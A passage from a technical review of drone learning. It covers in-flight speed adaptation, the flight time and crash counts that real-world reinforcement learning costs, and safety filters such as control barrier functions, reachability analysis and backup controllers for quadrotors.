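$E_k$ is the predicted tracking error at step $k$, and $E_{\text{th}}$ is a threshold. The first term penalizes slow flight. The function $\Psi$ adds almost nothing when the error is well below the threshold and rises steadily above it. The sharpness $\kappa$ sets how abrupt the change is, and the two weights $\lambda$ set the balance between speed and error.

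To adjust $\alpha$, the computer needs to know how a faster schedule would affect the error. It would be risky to find out by trial, so the computer takes the flight just recorded and calculates how each state would have shifted if the schedule had been slightly different. If $S_k$ is the shift in the state at step $k$ per unit change in $\alpha$, then

$$S_{k+1} = A_k S_k + B_k \frac{du_k}{d\alpha}, \qquad S_0 = 0$$

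$A_k$ and $B_k$ give the hybrid model's estimate of how the current state and command affect the next state. The term $du_k/d\alpha$ includes the policy's reaction to the new schedule. The method is accurate for small changes to the speed of a real flight.

A simple example shows where the rule settles. The numbers are illustrative, apart from the threshold of 0.35 m, which Ren and colleagues used in simulation. Take one time step, a speed weight of 1, a sharpness of 20 and an error slope $dE/d\alpha$ of −0.5, which means that a schedule 0.1 slower reduces the error by 5 cm. The rule stops adjusting $\alpha$ when the slope of the cost is zero:

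$$1 - 0.5\,\lambda_{\text{safe}}\,\Psi'(E - 0.35) = 0, \qquad \Psi'(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20z}}$$

With a safety weight of 10, $\Psi'$ must equal 0.2, which happens at an error of 0.28 m. With a safety weight of 3, $\Psi'$ must equal two thirds, and the rule settles at an error of 0.385 m, above the threshold. With a weight of 2 or less, the slope is not zero at any error, and the aircraft keeps speeding up until $\alpha$ reaches a preset minimum.

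$\Psi$, which Ren and colleagues call a barrier, is a penalty that a large enough gain in speed can outweigh. A high safety weight keeps the predicted error below the threshold, and adding time steps strengthens the penalty further. Neither guarantees that the real error will stay below the threshold, because the rule uses the model's predicted error, which can be too low if there is a gust or the correction is wrong.

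Ren and colleagues also published a recorded, apparently simulated run of their code. Before the first correction, the aircraft strayed an average of 0.85 m from its path, more than twice the error threshold. It then sped up over nine updates until $\alpha$ reached its minimum of 0.25. The final error was only 0.07 m, so the preset minimum, not the error threshold, limited the speed in that run.

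### From 2.0 to 7.3 m/s

A real quadrotor flying back and forth along a line increased its top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flight, or roughly 11 updates. On a figure-eight, top speed rose from 2.2 to 7.2 m/s in about the same time. Flying a fixed path 3.65 times as fast takes more than 13 times the acceleration, so the final policies had to fly very differently from the first ones.

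Ren and colleagues judged how much speed was left to gain by calculating the fastest possible laps for an ideal aircraft without delays. One calculation used the same limits on thrust and body-rate commands as the real aircraft, including a maximum rotation rate of 6 radians per second, or about one turn a second. The other limited only the thrust of each rotor.

| Lap time in seconds | Figure-eight | Line |
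|---|---|---|
| Limit set by the rotors | 2.02 | 1.42 |
| Limit set by the permitted commands | 2.24 | 1.49 |
| Real flight after learning | 2.60 | 2.30 |

The figure-eight took 16% longer than the theoretical minimum under the command limits. The policy was already requesting the maximum rotation rate much of the time, which suggests it could not have flown much faster. The line took 54% longer than its theoretical minimum. Its abrupt reversals are more sensitive to motor delay and air resistance, which the ideal calculation leaves out, so part of that gap may be impossible to close.

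The Delft racer flew much faster with fixed weights, although it had a longer course and its team had prepared the simulator with high-speed flight data. Ren and colleagues claim an advantage because they skipped this preparation. Their aircraft began with a slow policy and a simple model, and in less than two minutes it reached a speed close to its command limits on the figure-eight.

The team also altered the aircraft and let it learn the figure-eight again. In one test they added a 60 g payload to the 192 g quadrotor, the same load as in the payload example. In another they clipped the propeller tips, and in a third they did both. Each change caused large tracking errors at first, but they dropped sharply after a single update. The aircraft then accelerated to a new top speed, lower than before the change. The advantage over fixed caution is that the aircraft slowed down only as much as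 its condition required.

In one test, the quadrotor visited three landmarks while a fan blew across its route. After two minutes of learning, the flight took 7 seconds instead of 12. The updated policy compensated for the wind, and the resulting accuracy allowed the quadrotor to fly faster.

Simulations helped separate these effects. In a 5 m/s wind, a version without the residual model never got beyond 4.7 m/s, because its tracking errors kept the rule from speeding it up further. With the residual model, the average error fell to 0.06 m after one update, and the top speed rose from 2.6 to 6.8 m/s over ten updates. A version that corrected acceleration but not rotation became less accurate as it sped up, and removing the anchoring made the laps slower. All of these versions, including the one based on Pan's system, used the same rule for speeding up. The simulations show which parts of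 Ren's design contribute to its speed, but they don't compare the design with a rival system as originally built.

### What the laboratory supplied

Both systems depended on motion-capture cameras that measured the aircraft's position 100 times a second. Outdoors, the aircraft would have to estimate its position from satellites or its own sensors, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that fast flight makes such estimates noisier and slower. The learning also depended on a desktop graphics processor, an Nvidia RTX 4090, which is far too heavy and uses far too much power for a 192 g quadrotor. The policy also runs on the workstation, so if the radio link fails, the aircraft loses its commands as well as its updates.

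The speed rule works only with a fixed path, so it can slow the aircraft before a difficult turn but cannot choose a wider one. It also has no term for obstacles. A tracking error of 0.30 m is within the 0.35 m threshold, but if the path passes 0.25 m from a pillar, the aircraft could hit it. Ren and colleagues suggest that future work adjust the path along with the speed and add obstacle constraints.

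The log still covers only conditions the aircraft has already flown in, so each increase in speed requires a small extrapolation. Ren and colleagues leave safe exploration of unfamiliar conditions to future research.

### Training a policy during a throw

In *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) cut training time much further. They used Crazyflow, a differentiable simulator for quadrotors, to train a new policy from random weights while a small drone was in the air after a person had thrown it. The simulator predicted the drone's position, speed and attitude half a second ahead, and the policy was trained to recover from states close to that prediction. Training took 0.37 seconds.

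The policy had to be tiny to meet the deadline. It had 20 inputs, two layers of 8 units and 4 outputs, with 276 weights in total. Training used 180,000 simulated steps on 32 virtual drones and ran on a workstation's main processor, which is faster than a graphics processor for so few drones. The team modified the drone's radio software to send about 8,400 weights a second, so the whole network could reach the aircraft in about 33 milliseconds. Unlike the Zurich policies, it ran on board and commanded the motors directly, 500 times a second.

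The policies caught the drone in 17 of 20 throws. When the team removed a propeller guard and fitted a lighter battery without updating the simulator to match, the policies caught it in 16 of 20. With so few throws, the difference could easily be due to chance.

In a further test, Schuck and colleagues trained the policies on random throws instead of the predicted state, and the policies again caught the drone in 17 of 20 attempts. The team takes this as proof that the network learned a general recovery skill rather than a plan for one throw. The result also means that training in mid-air had no measurable benefit in this task, because the team could have trained an equally good policy before the throw.

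Crazyflow's throws also differ from the Zurich flights in that the team had measured the drone's physics carefully beforehand and did not use data recorded during the throw to correct the simulator. A drone with an unknown load would need that correction before training could begin. Fitting the residual model in Pan's system takes about 2 seconds, four times as long as the Crazyflow team had for training the policy and sending it to the drone.

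## How much flight time and how many crashes learning costs

The Zurich systems learn from a minute or two of flight, so flight time alone no longer rules out learning on a real aircraft. The number of crashes is harder to judge because few teams count them. Earlier systems learned directly from real trials, and in one project the researchers crashed the aircraft on purpose.

### 11,500 deliberate collisions

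Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, wanted a drone to avoid indoor obstacles using only a camera. Human pilots rarely hit avoidable obstacles, so recordings of their flights contain few examples of what to avoid. The team therefore programmed a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a cheap hobby quadrotor, to fly straight in a random direction until it hit something, then return to its starting point and repeat.

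The drone collided 11,500 times in 20 indoor places during more than 40 hours of flight, or about once every 13 seconds. At five minutes of flight per battery charge, that takes at least 480 charges. The accelerometer recorded the moment of each impact, so the software could automatically label images from the start of each flight as safe to fly towards and those just before impact as unsafe.

A network that could already recognize objects in photographs learned to tell the two groups apart. In flight, it classified the whole camera image, the left part and the right part separately. If the way ahead looked safe, the drone flew on and steered towards the safer side. Otherwise it stopped and turned until it found a clear direction.

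The team tested the drone five times in each of six places, two of which had supplied training data. Its average distance before a collision ranged from 22 to 115 m, depending on the place. With a method that estimated distances from camera images, the average was 3 to 26 m, partly because that method treated glass as open space. Human pilots flew further than the drone in four places, but the drone flew further in a narrow hallway, with and without chairs in the way.

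This approach depended on collisions doing little damage. A protective hull shielded the propellers, and the drone averaged only about 0.5 m/s in the tests. Since impact energy rises with the square of speed, a collision at the 7.3 m/s that Ren and colleagues reached would release about 200 times as much energy per kilogram.

Later projects avoided most of the damage. Kang's team needed only an hour of real flight because its network had already learned to process images in simulation. *VizFlyt* (2025) feeds a real drone computer-generated camera images of obstacles as it flies, because frequent crashes make tests among real obstacles slow and expensive.

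### Fifty descents over artificial grass

van Dam and van Kampen (2020), in *Obstacle avoidance for quadrotors using reinforcement learning and obstacle-airflow interactions*, gave the learning algorithm a much smaller task. Propellers produce extra lift close to the ground, and the researchers wanted a quadrotor to use this effect to notice a surface below it. Their 420 g Parrot Bebop descended from 1 m at 0.3 m/s. The policy received an estimate of the unexplained vertical force and its own previous choice. It could continue the descent, hover for half a second or climb at full thrust for one second. A conventional controller did the rest of the flying.

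In the study, a "crash" meant that the aircraft came within 5 cm of the surface. A safety controller, which received the true height from motion-capture cameras, then took the aircraft back up to 1 m, so the algorithm could learn from its failures without breaking anything.

The policy was also tiny. It divided the force into nine ranges and distinguished three possible previous choices, which makes 27 situations. With three choices available in each, the algorithm had only 81 values to learn.

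The researchers trained five policies from scratch, using 50 real descents for each. Training took about 15 minutes per policy, including battery changes. In 20 test descents, the best of the five climbed away correctly 16 times, crashed twice and climbed too early twice. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 58 to 92%.

The researchers estimate that 20 to 25% of training runs find the best policy, so five runs have only a 67 to 76% chance of finding it at least once. Reaching a 95% chance would take 11 to 14 runs, or about three hours. The 50 descents also exclude preparation in simulation. To choose the learning rate and other settings, the researchers trained 2,160 policies for 500 simulated descents each, or 1.08 million descents in total.

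Real training also didn't produce a clearly better policy. A policy trained in simulation climbed correctly in 16 of 20 real descents, the same number as the policy trained on real flights. The researchers then continued training the simulation policy in five runs of 100 real descents each. Four runs ended with the original policy. The fifth produced a policy that waited for a stronger force before climbing and crashed in 19 of 20 tests.

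### Hovering from three minutes of data

Lambert, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also removed the conventional controller. Their 27 g Crazyflie had to learn to stay level by commanding its motors directly, without a simulator or a demonstration. A computer first sent random motor commands and recorded about eight seconds of usable data, from which a network learned to predict how the aircraft would move. The computer then used the network fifty times a second to compare 5,000 random commands over the next quarter of a second, and sent the one predicted to keep the aircraft most level.

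The team retrained the network after every ten flights. After twelve rounds, they had about three minutes of usable data, and the quadrotor could hover for up to six seconds. Many flights ended when it drifted into an obstacle or tilted by more than 40 degrees, which triggered an emergency stop. The drift was at least partly due to the aircraft's inability to measure its position, since it also drifted into obstacles after a similar time under its standard controller.

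The three-minute figure also leaves out wear on the aircraft. A collision could change the motor signals needed for hovering by more than 10%, so data from before the collision described a slightly different quadrotor. The gyroscope also became noisier with use. The team abandoned a promising series of flights at 75 commands a second because, after several collisions, the quadrotor no longer took off cleanly. More data would probably have lengthened the flights, but the team thought collecting it was unrealistic without a safer way to learn.

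### Why a fall costs less than a crash

Lambert and colleagues contrast their quadrotor with a six-legged robot that Nagabandi and colleagues controlled in 2018 using a similar combination of a learned model and search. The six-legged robot is statically stable, meaning it stays upright when it stops moving, so it can tolerate slower commands and larger errors.

A quadrotor that loses power 1.5 m above the floor hits it at 5.4 m/s, whereas a legged robot whose body drops 10 cm lands at 1.4 m/s, with one fifteenth of the energy per kilogram. Both heights are illustrative. The legged robot can often continue from where it fell, but someone usually has to collect the quadrotor, inspect it and launch it again.

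*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy, trained in simulation, that uses propellers that can push in either direction to right a quadrotor lying on the ground and return it to a hover. This could save the trip to collect the aircraft after a crash, but not the repairs.

### How a learned model saves flight time

Reinforcement learning without a model finds good commands by trying them and comparing the rewards, which can take many trials. *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025) reports that, in simulation, training in a single stage failed even after 100 million steps, but dividing the task into three stages solved the problem. At 100 steps a second, a Crazyflie, which flies for about seven minutes per charge, would need almost 2,400 charges to fly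 100 million steps.

Learning a model of the aircraft makes better use of the same flight, because every recorded step shows how the aircraft responds, even if the flight went badly. The policy can then be trained in the model for as long as necessary. Pan and colleagues update a hovering policy in flight, training it on 450 simulated steps for every recorded one.

*Learning to Fly via Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues, 2020) describes a drone that learned to fly to marked positions from less than 30 minutes of real flight. The team learned the entire model from flight data, with no physics formulas. A conventional controller kept the drone stable whenever it received no commands. The drone still hit obstacles "every now and then" while exploring, so the team built it a stronger frame. The Zurich systems need less flight time partly because physics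 formulas already supply most of their model.

However, an error in the model affects every simulated flight. If a collision reduces thrust, a policy could practise for a whole update of 45,000 steps before the model included the change. Pan and colleagues also warn that data collection and policy training depend on each other. A biased correction can produce a worse policy, whose flights then supply the data for the next correction.

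### Reusing what the aircraft has already learned

Xing and colleagues try to avoid paying for the same lesson twice. As in Rapid Motor Adaptation, a network estimates the current condition, $z$, from recent flight. The policy receives this estimate, and so does the residual model $D$:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + D(s_t, a_t, z_t)$$

Here $f$ is the physics model. The system trains the policy with random values of $z$, which simulate many conditions like those in the flight data. When a familiar wind returned in real flight, the policy recovered in about one second without new training. The system of Pan and colleagues, which had to refit its correction, took about five seconds.

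Adapting to a new condition still takes flight time. After the team cut a propeller, the tracking error was 52 cm. It fell to 24 cm within two rounds of learning and eventually to 12 cm.

The table compares these projects with the main systems from earlier sections. The flight times are not strictly comparable because some count only usable data and others include battery changes.

| Work | Simulated training | Real flight for learning | Crashes reported | Result |
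|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAPTOR* | 1 billion steps for the teachers | None | None in real training, since there was none | One fixed policy flew ten quadrotors |
| Neural-Fly | None | 12 minutes | A conventional controller flew, so no learning by trial | 8.7 cm error in a 12.1 m/s wind |
| Swift | 120 million steps | 50 seconds, plus earlier recordings | Eight race losses after collisions | Won 15 of 25 races |
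| Gandhi and colleagues | No simulated flight | Over 40 hours | 11,500, deliberate | 22 to 115 m before a collision |
| Lambert and colleagues | Only in the learned model | 3 minutes of usable data | Frequent, no count | Hovered for up to 6 seconds |
| Becker-Ehmck and colleagues | Only in the learned model | Under 30 minutes | Occasional, no count | Flew to marked positions |
| van Dam and van Kampen | 1.08 million descents to choose settings | 15 minutes per policy | Two near-contacts in 20 tests, no count for training | Best of five policies succeeded in 16 of 20 tests |
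| Pan and colleagues | 4.5 million steps, then 45,000 per update | 10 to 15 seconds | No count for real flights | Compensated for wind and an added load |
| Ren and colleagues | No total | About 100 seconds | No count | Top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s |
| Xing and colleagues | No total | No total | No count | Error fell from 41 to 9 cm in changing wind |

None of the three Zurich teams gives a crash count for its real flights. Pan and colleagues mention crashes only in simulation, and only for DATT. Ren and colleagues describe their flights as reliable but do not say how many learning runs they attempted. The published results therefore do not show whether the aircraft ever crashed.

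### How little a crash-free demonstration proves

Even a count of zero would say little after a few flights. If each run has a probability $p$ of ending in a crash, the chance of $n$ independent runs without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 runs without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With five runs, the number of trials Xing and colleagues flew in each setting, that upper limit is 45%. It takes 299 crash-free runs to show that the rate is below 1%.

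By the same reasoning, if crashes occur at a constant rate, $T$ minutes of flight without one give an upper limit of about $3/T$ crashes a minute. The two 100-second learning runs and the two-minute inspection run of Ren and colleagues add up to 5.3 minutes. Even if all three were free of crashes, they would be too short to rule out a rate as high as 0.56 a minute, or one crash every 107 seconds, though a rate that high is improbable.

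These limits are also optimistic because they assume independent runs. Thirty laps with the same battery, room and wind are much the same test repeated. The policy also changes during learning, so a safe first minute is only weak evidence that the faster policy used in the second minute is safe.

### When learning pays for itself

Learning can still be worthwhile if it makes later flights safer. Let $\lambda_0$ be the crash risk per minute with the old policy, $\lambda_L$ the risk while learning and $\lambda_1$ the risk afterwards. If learning takes $T$ minutes, the extra risk pays for itself after a further

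$$t = T\,\frac{\lambda_L - \lambda_0}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}$$

minutes in the same conditions. Take two minutes of learning at 1% a minute, with a risk of 0.2% before and 0.1% after. These rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones. Learning adds 0.8 percentage points of risk in each of the two minutes, or 1.6 in total. Afterwards it saves 0.1 points a minute, so it breaks even after 16 minutes.

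If the wind changes after ten minutes, this aircraft would have been safer with its old policy. If learning lowers the risk only to 0.15%, the break-even time doubles to 32 minutes.

The result is very different if the old policy is already dangerous. With a damaged propeller, its risk might also be 1% a minute. Learning then adds no risk, and every minute flown afterwards is safer. The case for learning in flight is therefore much stronger for an aircraft that can barely stay in the air than for one that strays a few centimetres from its path.

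Where the aircraft learns also matters. Suppose it practises above a safety net, where a crash does a tenth of the usual damage, and the two minutes of practice are extra flight rather than part of a job. The practice then adds the equivalent of 0.2 points of ordinary crash risk, which the aircraft makes up for in two minutes. Practising above a net works for a new payload, which the aircraft can carry there, but not for a gust it meets on the way to its destination.

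### The flights that would settle the dispute

Measuring crash risks as low as those in the example would take far more flying than any of these projects has done. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a risk of 0.2% a minute and one of 0.1%, a team would need to fly each policy for about 380 hours, with about 70 crashes in total.

A harsher test would be more practical. Researchers could add loads, clip propellers and switch on fans until a fixed policy crashed in about 20% of flights. About 200 flights per method would then usually be enough to detect a reduction to 10%. The comparison should include a policy with memory, such as *RAPTOR*'s, and a controller that adjusts a few coefficients, because either might prevent as many crashes without the risk of retraining in the air. Researchers would need to test every method under the same changes on the same type of aircraft,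 in random order.

The crash count should include the learning period and any abandoned attempts. Each record should give the flight time, the speed at impact, the parts replaced and each time a person or safety controller took over. If those interventions had been left out, the Delft Bebop's near-contacts would have looked like crash-free learning. Some teams already publish their failures, as Schuck and colleagues did for their throws and Bahnam and colleagues for their racing flights.

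## Safety filters and backup controllers

An aircraft that learns in flight will sometimes fly with a bad policy. A safety filter is meant to prevent a crash when that happens. It checks each command and alters any that would take the aircraft out of a set of safe states. The limits it places on motor commands depend on the aircraft's state, not on the policy's weights, so its guarantee can still hold after the policy is updated.

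Safe exploration allows an aircraft to try commands with uncertain results as it learns, but no trial may break a stated constraint, such as a minimum distance from a wall. This is stricter than requiring only the final policy to be safe, because the constraint also applies during training.

A state is safe only if some series of commands can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. The safe set is smaller than the set of states that satisfy the constraint. For example, an aircraft 1 m from a wall and approaching it at 7.3 m/s has not yet violated the constraint, but no command can stop it in time. The safe set depends on how hard the aircraft can brake, so engineers need a model of the aircraft, or a great many tests, to find it.

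### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The aircraft's maximum allowed approach speed falls as it nears the boundary. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a wall, the policy commands velocity directly and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The aircraft may then approach at up to 6 m/s when it is 3 m away and 2 m/s when it is 1 m away. As long as the condition holds, $h$ shrinks no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$ and never becomes negative.

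At every step, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\|u-u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x), \quad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}$$

The filter passes the policy's command, $u_\pi$, unchanged if it meets both conditions. Otherwise, the filter sends the closest command that does. Both conditions are hard limits, unlike the penalty that Ren and colleagues call a barrier.

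A quadrotor's command affects its acceleration, which takes time to change its distance from a wall. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, therefore applies the condition twice. With the same $\alpha$ both times, it becomes

$$\ddot h + 2\alpha\,\dot h + \alpha^2 h \ge 0$$

For an aircraft approaching a flat wall at speed $v$, this requires braking of at least $2\alpha v - \alpha^2 h$. With $\alpha = 2$, the value in Rahmadiansah's simulations, an aircraft coasting at 7.3 m/s must start to brake 7.3 m from the wall. The required braking peaks at 5.4 m/s² half a second later, then decreases as the aircraft slowly nears the wall. A larger $\alpha$ lets the policy fly without intervention for longer but requires harder braking at the end.

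The condition also assumes continuous correction. With a filter that runs 50 times a second, an aircraft flying at 7.3 m/s travels about 15 cm between corrections. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *CBF-RL* that, for a simple model, corrections made at intervals can let $h$ fall below its intended limit, but by an amount that approaches zero as the intervals get shorter.

### Reachability with a model updated from data

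Reachability analysis works backwards from a collision. It finds every state from which the worst permitted disturbance could force a crash, whatever the controller did. The remaining states form the safe set. For an aircraft that can brake at $b$ against a disturbance of at most $D$, the safe states are those whose distance from the wall satisfies

$$h \ge \frac{v^2}{2(b-D)}$$

Inside this set, the policy can issue any command. The filter overrides it only at the boundary, using the command that most effectively moves the aircraft away from the boundary. This gives the policy more room to learn than a barrier filter that starts braking early, but assuming a large disturbance $D$ can shrink the safe set until the policy has hardly any room left.

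*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2019) estimates the disturbance from flight data using a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. As evidence accumulates, the likely range of disturbances can narrow and the safe set can grow. If new measurements fall outside the predicted range, the system treats the safe set as less reliable and intervenes earlier.

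They tested this on a real quadrotor, which learned a flight controller by reinforcement learning without crashing. When they introduced a strong disturbance in mid-flight, the quadrotor retreated from it. Their safety analysis treated the aircraft as a point mass. Such simplifications are common because the standard calculation covers a grid of states, which grows rapidly with each added variable. With 50 values per variable, a grid of position and speed has 2,500 states, while a grid of six variables has almost 16 billion.

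### Safe Bayesian tuning

Another approach chooses which controllers to try and leaves the individual commands alone. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2016), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, start from controller settings that fly poorly but safely. After each trial, a Gaussian process predicts how well other settings $a$ would perform, with a mean $\mu(a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(a)$. The algorithm tries a setting only if even a pessimistic prediction exceeds a required score:

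$$\mu(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a) \ge J_{\min}$$

Suppose the required score is 60 and $\beta$ is 2. A setting close to one already tested might have a predicted score of 78 with an uncertainty of 5. Its pessimistic score is 68, so the algorithm may try it. A more distant setting might have a predicted score of 85 with an uncertainty of 15. Its pessimistic score is 55, so the algorithm may not try it until nearby trials have reduced the uncertainty.

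In tests on a real quadrotor, the method tuned the controller quickly and without human intervention. It works much better for a handful of settings than for a network with thousands of weights, because the number of trials needed to explore safely grows quickly with the number of values being tuned. It also assumes that similar settings perform similarly and that the aircraft stays the same, so scores measured before a payload change are no longer reliable.

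### Handing over to a backup controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted backup controller. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and switches control to the backup controller when the aircraft gets too close to the edge of its safe set. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup controller. The standards organization ASTM International describes this arrangement for aircraft in its practice F3269 and calls it run-time assurance.

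The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while that controller can still recover the aircraft. If the handover takes a tenth of a second, an aircraft at 7.3 m/s covers another 73 cm before the backup controller has any effect. The learned policy may also leave the aircraft steeply tilted or rotating fast, and a backup controller that hovers reliably from level flight may fail to recover from that state.

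*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) includes this recovery in the filter itself. The filter, built for a four-legged robot, predicts a stopping manoeuvre before it accepts each command. It checks distances in 120 directions at 20 future moments and combines all 2,400 into a single condition. A command therefore fails if it would leave the robot no room to stop, even if it keeps enough distance now.

### Braking with an unexpected payload

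All four methods depend on what the aircraft can do, and a filter can be wrong about that. Take an aircraft flying towards a wall at 7.3 m/s, the top speed of Ren's quadrotor. If it can brake at 10 m/s², it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{7.3^2}{2 \times 10} \approx 2.7 \text{ m}$$

to stop. Now hang the 60 g payload under the 192 g quadrotor. The same braking force has to slow 252 g, so the braking falls to 7.6 m/s² and the stopping distance rises to 3.5 m. A filter that still uses the old model waits until the aircraft is 2.7 m away, which is about 0.8 m too late. The aircraft reaches the wall at 3.6 m/s.

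This simplified calculation assumes a straight path and full braking from the first instant. A real quadrotor must first tilt backwards, by about 45 degrees to brake at 10 m/s² without losing height. At the maximum rotation rate that Ren and colleagues allowed, tilting that far takes 0.13 seconds, and the aircraft covers almost another metre in that time. Air resistance would shorten the stopping distance slightly.

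An engineer could set the filter to assume 7.6 m/s² at all times. That covers the payload, but an unloaded aircraft would then brake 0.8 m too early on every approach. With the barrier filter that starts braking 7.3 m away, the payload makes the aircraft overshoot the boundary by only about 4 cm in the same simplified model, because the filter keeps checking the aircraft's progress and commands more braking. However, this filter interferes with fast flight everywhere within 7 m of a wall, which in many laboratories is the whole room.

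Updating the filter's model from flight data would also help, but not immediately. Pan and colleagues' system can take 5 seconds to refit its residual model after a change, and an aircraft flying at 7.3 m/s travels 36 m in that time. It would be safer to slow the aircraft as soon as its motion stops matching the model, without waiting for the refit.

### What filtering does to training

A policy trained without a safety filter may work against one that is added later. If the policy keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps stopping it, the aircraft flies jerkily, which engineers call chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested whether a policy does better if the filter is already active in the simulator.

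Their filter runs a short simulation before accepting each command. In the main experiments, it simulated 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds, and required a path that obeyed every limit and ended in a set of states where a simple controller could keep the aircraft safe. The team changed training so that the filter corrected the policy's commands, the reward fell with the squared size of each correction, and every rollout began in a state from which the filter could find a safe path.

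The learning algorithm stored the policy's original command with the result of the corrected one, so the filter became part of the environment in which the policy learned to fly. A team that also fits a residual model must store the command that reached the motors. Otherwise, the filter's braking will be modeled as an effect of the wind. A similar error occurred in the fixed-wing simulation of Raguse and colleagues.

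In simulation, a quadrotor followed a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Without a filter or any penalty, 82.8% of training steps broke a constraint, compared with 0.22% with all three changes. The remaining violations occurred because the team had softened the constraints so that the optimization always had a solution.

Filtered training also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a total reward of 200 out of a possible 250. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so the filter saves no time in a simulator. It could still be worthwhile on a real aircraft, where flight time costs more than computing.

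Final performance improved less. With the filter switched on, the best filtered policies scored an average of 214, compared with 210 for policies trained with only a simple penalty for breaking constraints and 200 for policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. Scores typically varied by about 14 between tests.

The team then flew policies on a real Crazyflie, five times each, with the filter active. The best policies from filtered training scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for those trained with no penalty for violations and 312 for those trained with a simple penalty. The simple penalty therefore accounted for most of the improvement. All the policies had trained entirely in simulation, so the flights show that a filter can work with a trained policy on a real quadrotor, but not that it can protect a policy that is still learning in the air.

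The filter's proof requires an upper limit on the difference between the model and the aircraft. The largest error the team measured in the real flights was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so the team set the limit at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. The proof therefore does not cover the largest errors measured.

### Policies that depend on the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also switched the filter off in simulation. The policy that had scored 214 with the filter scored 31 without it, while policies that had never trained with a filter scored slightly better without it. With a penalty ten times as large, the filtered policy kept its average score, but its results varied much more. Every policy broke constraints without the filter.

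Yang and colleagues take the opposite position and filter only during simulated training, when they also reward the policy for proposing safe commands. Their humanoid robot then avoided real obstacles and climbed real stairs without the filter. They argue that a humanoid has too little computing power, and too noisy an estimate of its own state, to run a filter well.

Whether a policy can learn to fly safely without its filter probably depends on the task and on how strongly training penalizes the filter's corrections. Removing the filter is harder to justify for an aircraft that keeps learning, because even if the policy has learned to stay within the filter's limits, an update seconds later could undo that.

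Cinun and Hu found that the learning algorithm works better when it accounts for exactly how the filter will change a command. During training, they calculate how a small change in the policy's proposed command would alter the corrected command, and use the result to adjust the policy's weights. When they instead assumed that the filter changes nothing, success in an unfamiliar simulated environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. Training with the filter helped their four-legged robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings, but it succeeded in only 73.3% and 76.7% of runs on two real courses.

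### Acceleration limits in simulation

A barrier filter can fail even with a perfect model if the aircraft can't accelerate hard enough to follow the filter's commands. Rahmadiansah showed this with a simulated quadrotor flying at constant height among three circular obstacles. The intended path ran straight through the obstacles, and the filter had to keep the aircraft outside them with an additional margin of 45 cm.

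With acceleration limited to 2.5 or 0.75 m/s², the filter kept the aircraft just outside the margin. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², no permitted command satisfied the barrier condition for about 3.5 seconds of the 22-second flight. The simulation then used the original controller's command, capped at the acceleration limit. The aircraft flew through an obstacle about a metre in radius, its centre passing within 30 cm of the obstacle's centre.

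That unsafe flight would have ranked best of the filtered flights on tracking error alone. Its average error was 0.40 m, compared with at least 0.75 m for the others, because the aircraft took almost no evasive action.

Even the successful flights cleared their 45 cm margin by a millimetre or less. The model left out sensor noise, motor delay, and any uncertainty about the aircraft's position or the obstacles. Any of these would have used up that millimetre, and the 45 cm margin would have had to absorb the rest of the error.

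### Disturbances on real machines

Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, build braking into the barrier. If $\delta$ is the maximum braking deceleration and $d$ the distance left before the safety margin, the approach speed must stay below $\sqrt{2\delta d}$, which is the stopping-distance formula rearranged. At $d = 2.7$ m, the limit is 7.3 m/s for the unloaded quadrotor, but the correct limit with the payload is 6.4 m/s.

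To allow for wind, their controller adds a push away from the obstacle. Let $G$ be the strength with which a command can change the barrier value, and $\mu$ the largest disturbance. The push contributes at least $G^2$ to the barrier's rate of change, and the disturbance can subtract at most $G\mu$. However the two compare,

$$G^2 - G\mu = \left(G-\frac{\mu}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{\mu^2}{4} \ge -\frac{\mu^2}{4}$$

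The wind can therefore carry the aircraft slightly past the original boundary, but only by a limited distance, which the designer can add to the margin. Qi and colleagues report collision-free tracking in simulation and on real multicopters. Their proof holds only if the disturbance is limited and the braking value is correct.

A fixed limit has another drawback. If a gust can push with 3 m/s² for a fifth of a second, the filter must assume that it can do so forever. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, instead calculate the smallest total disturbance that could cause a crash while a fallback policy is in control:
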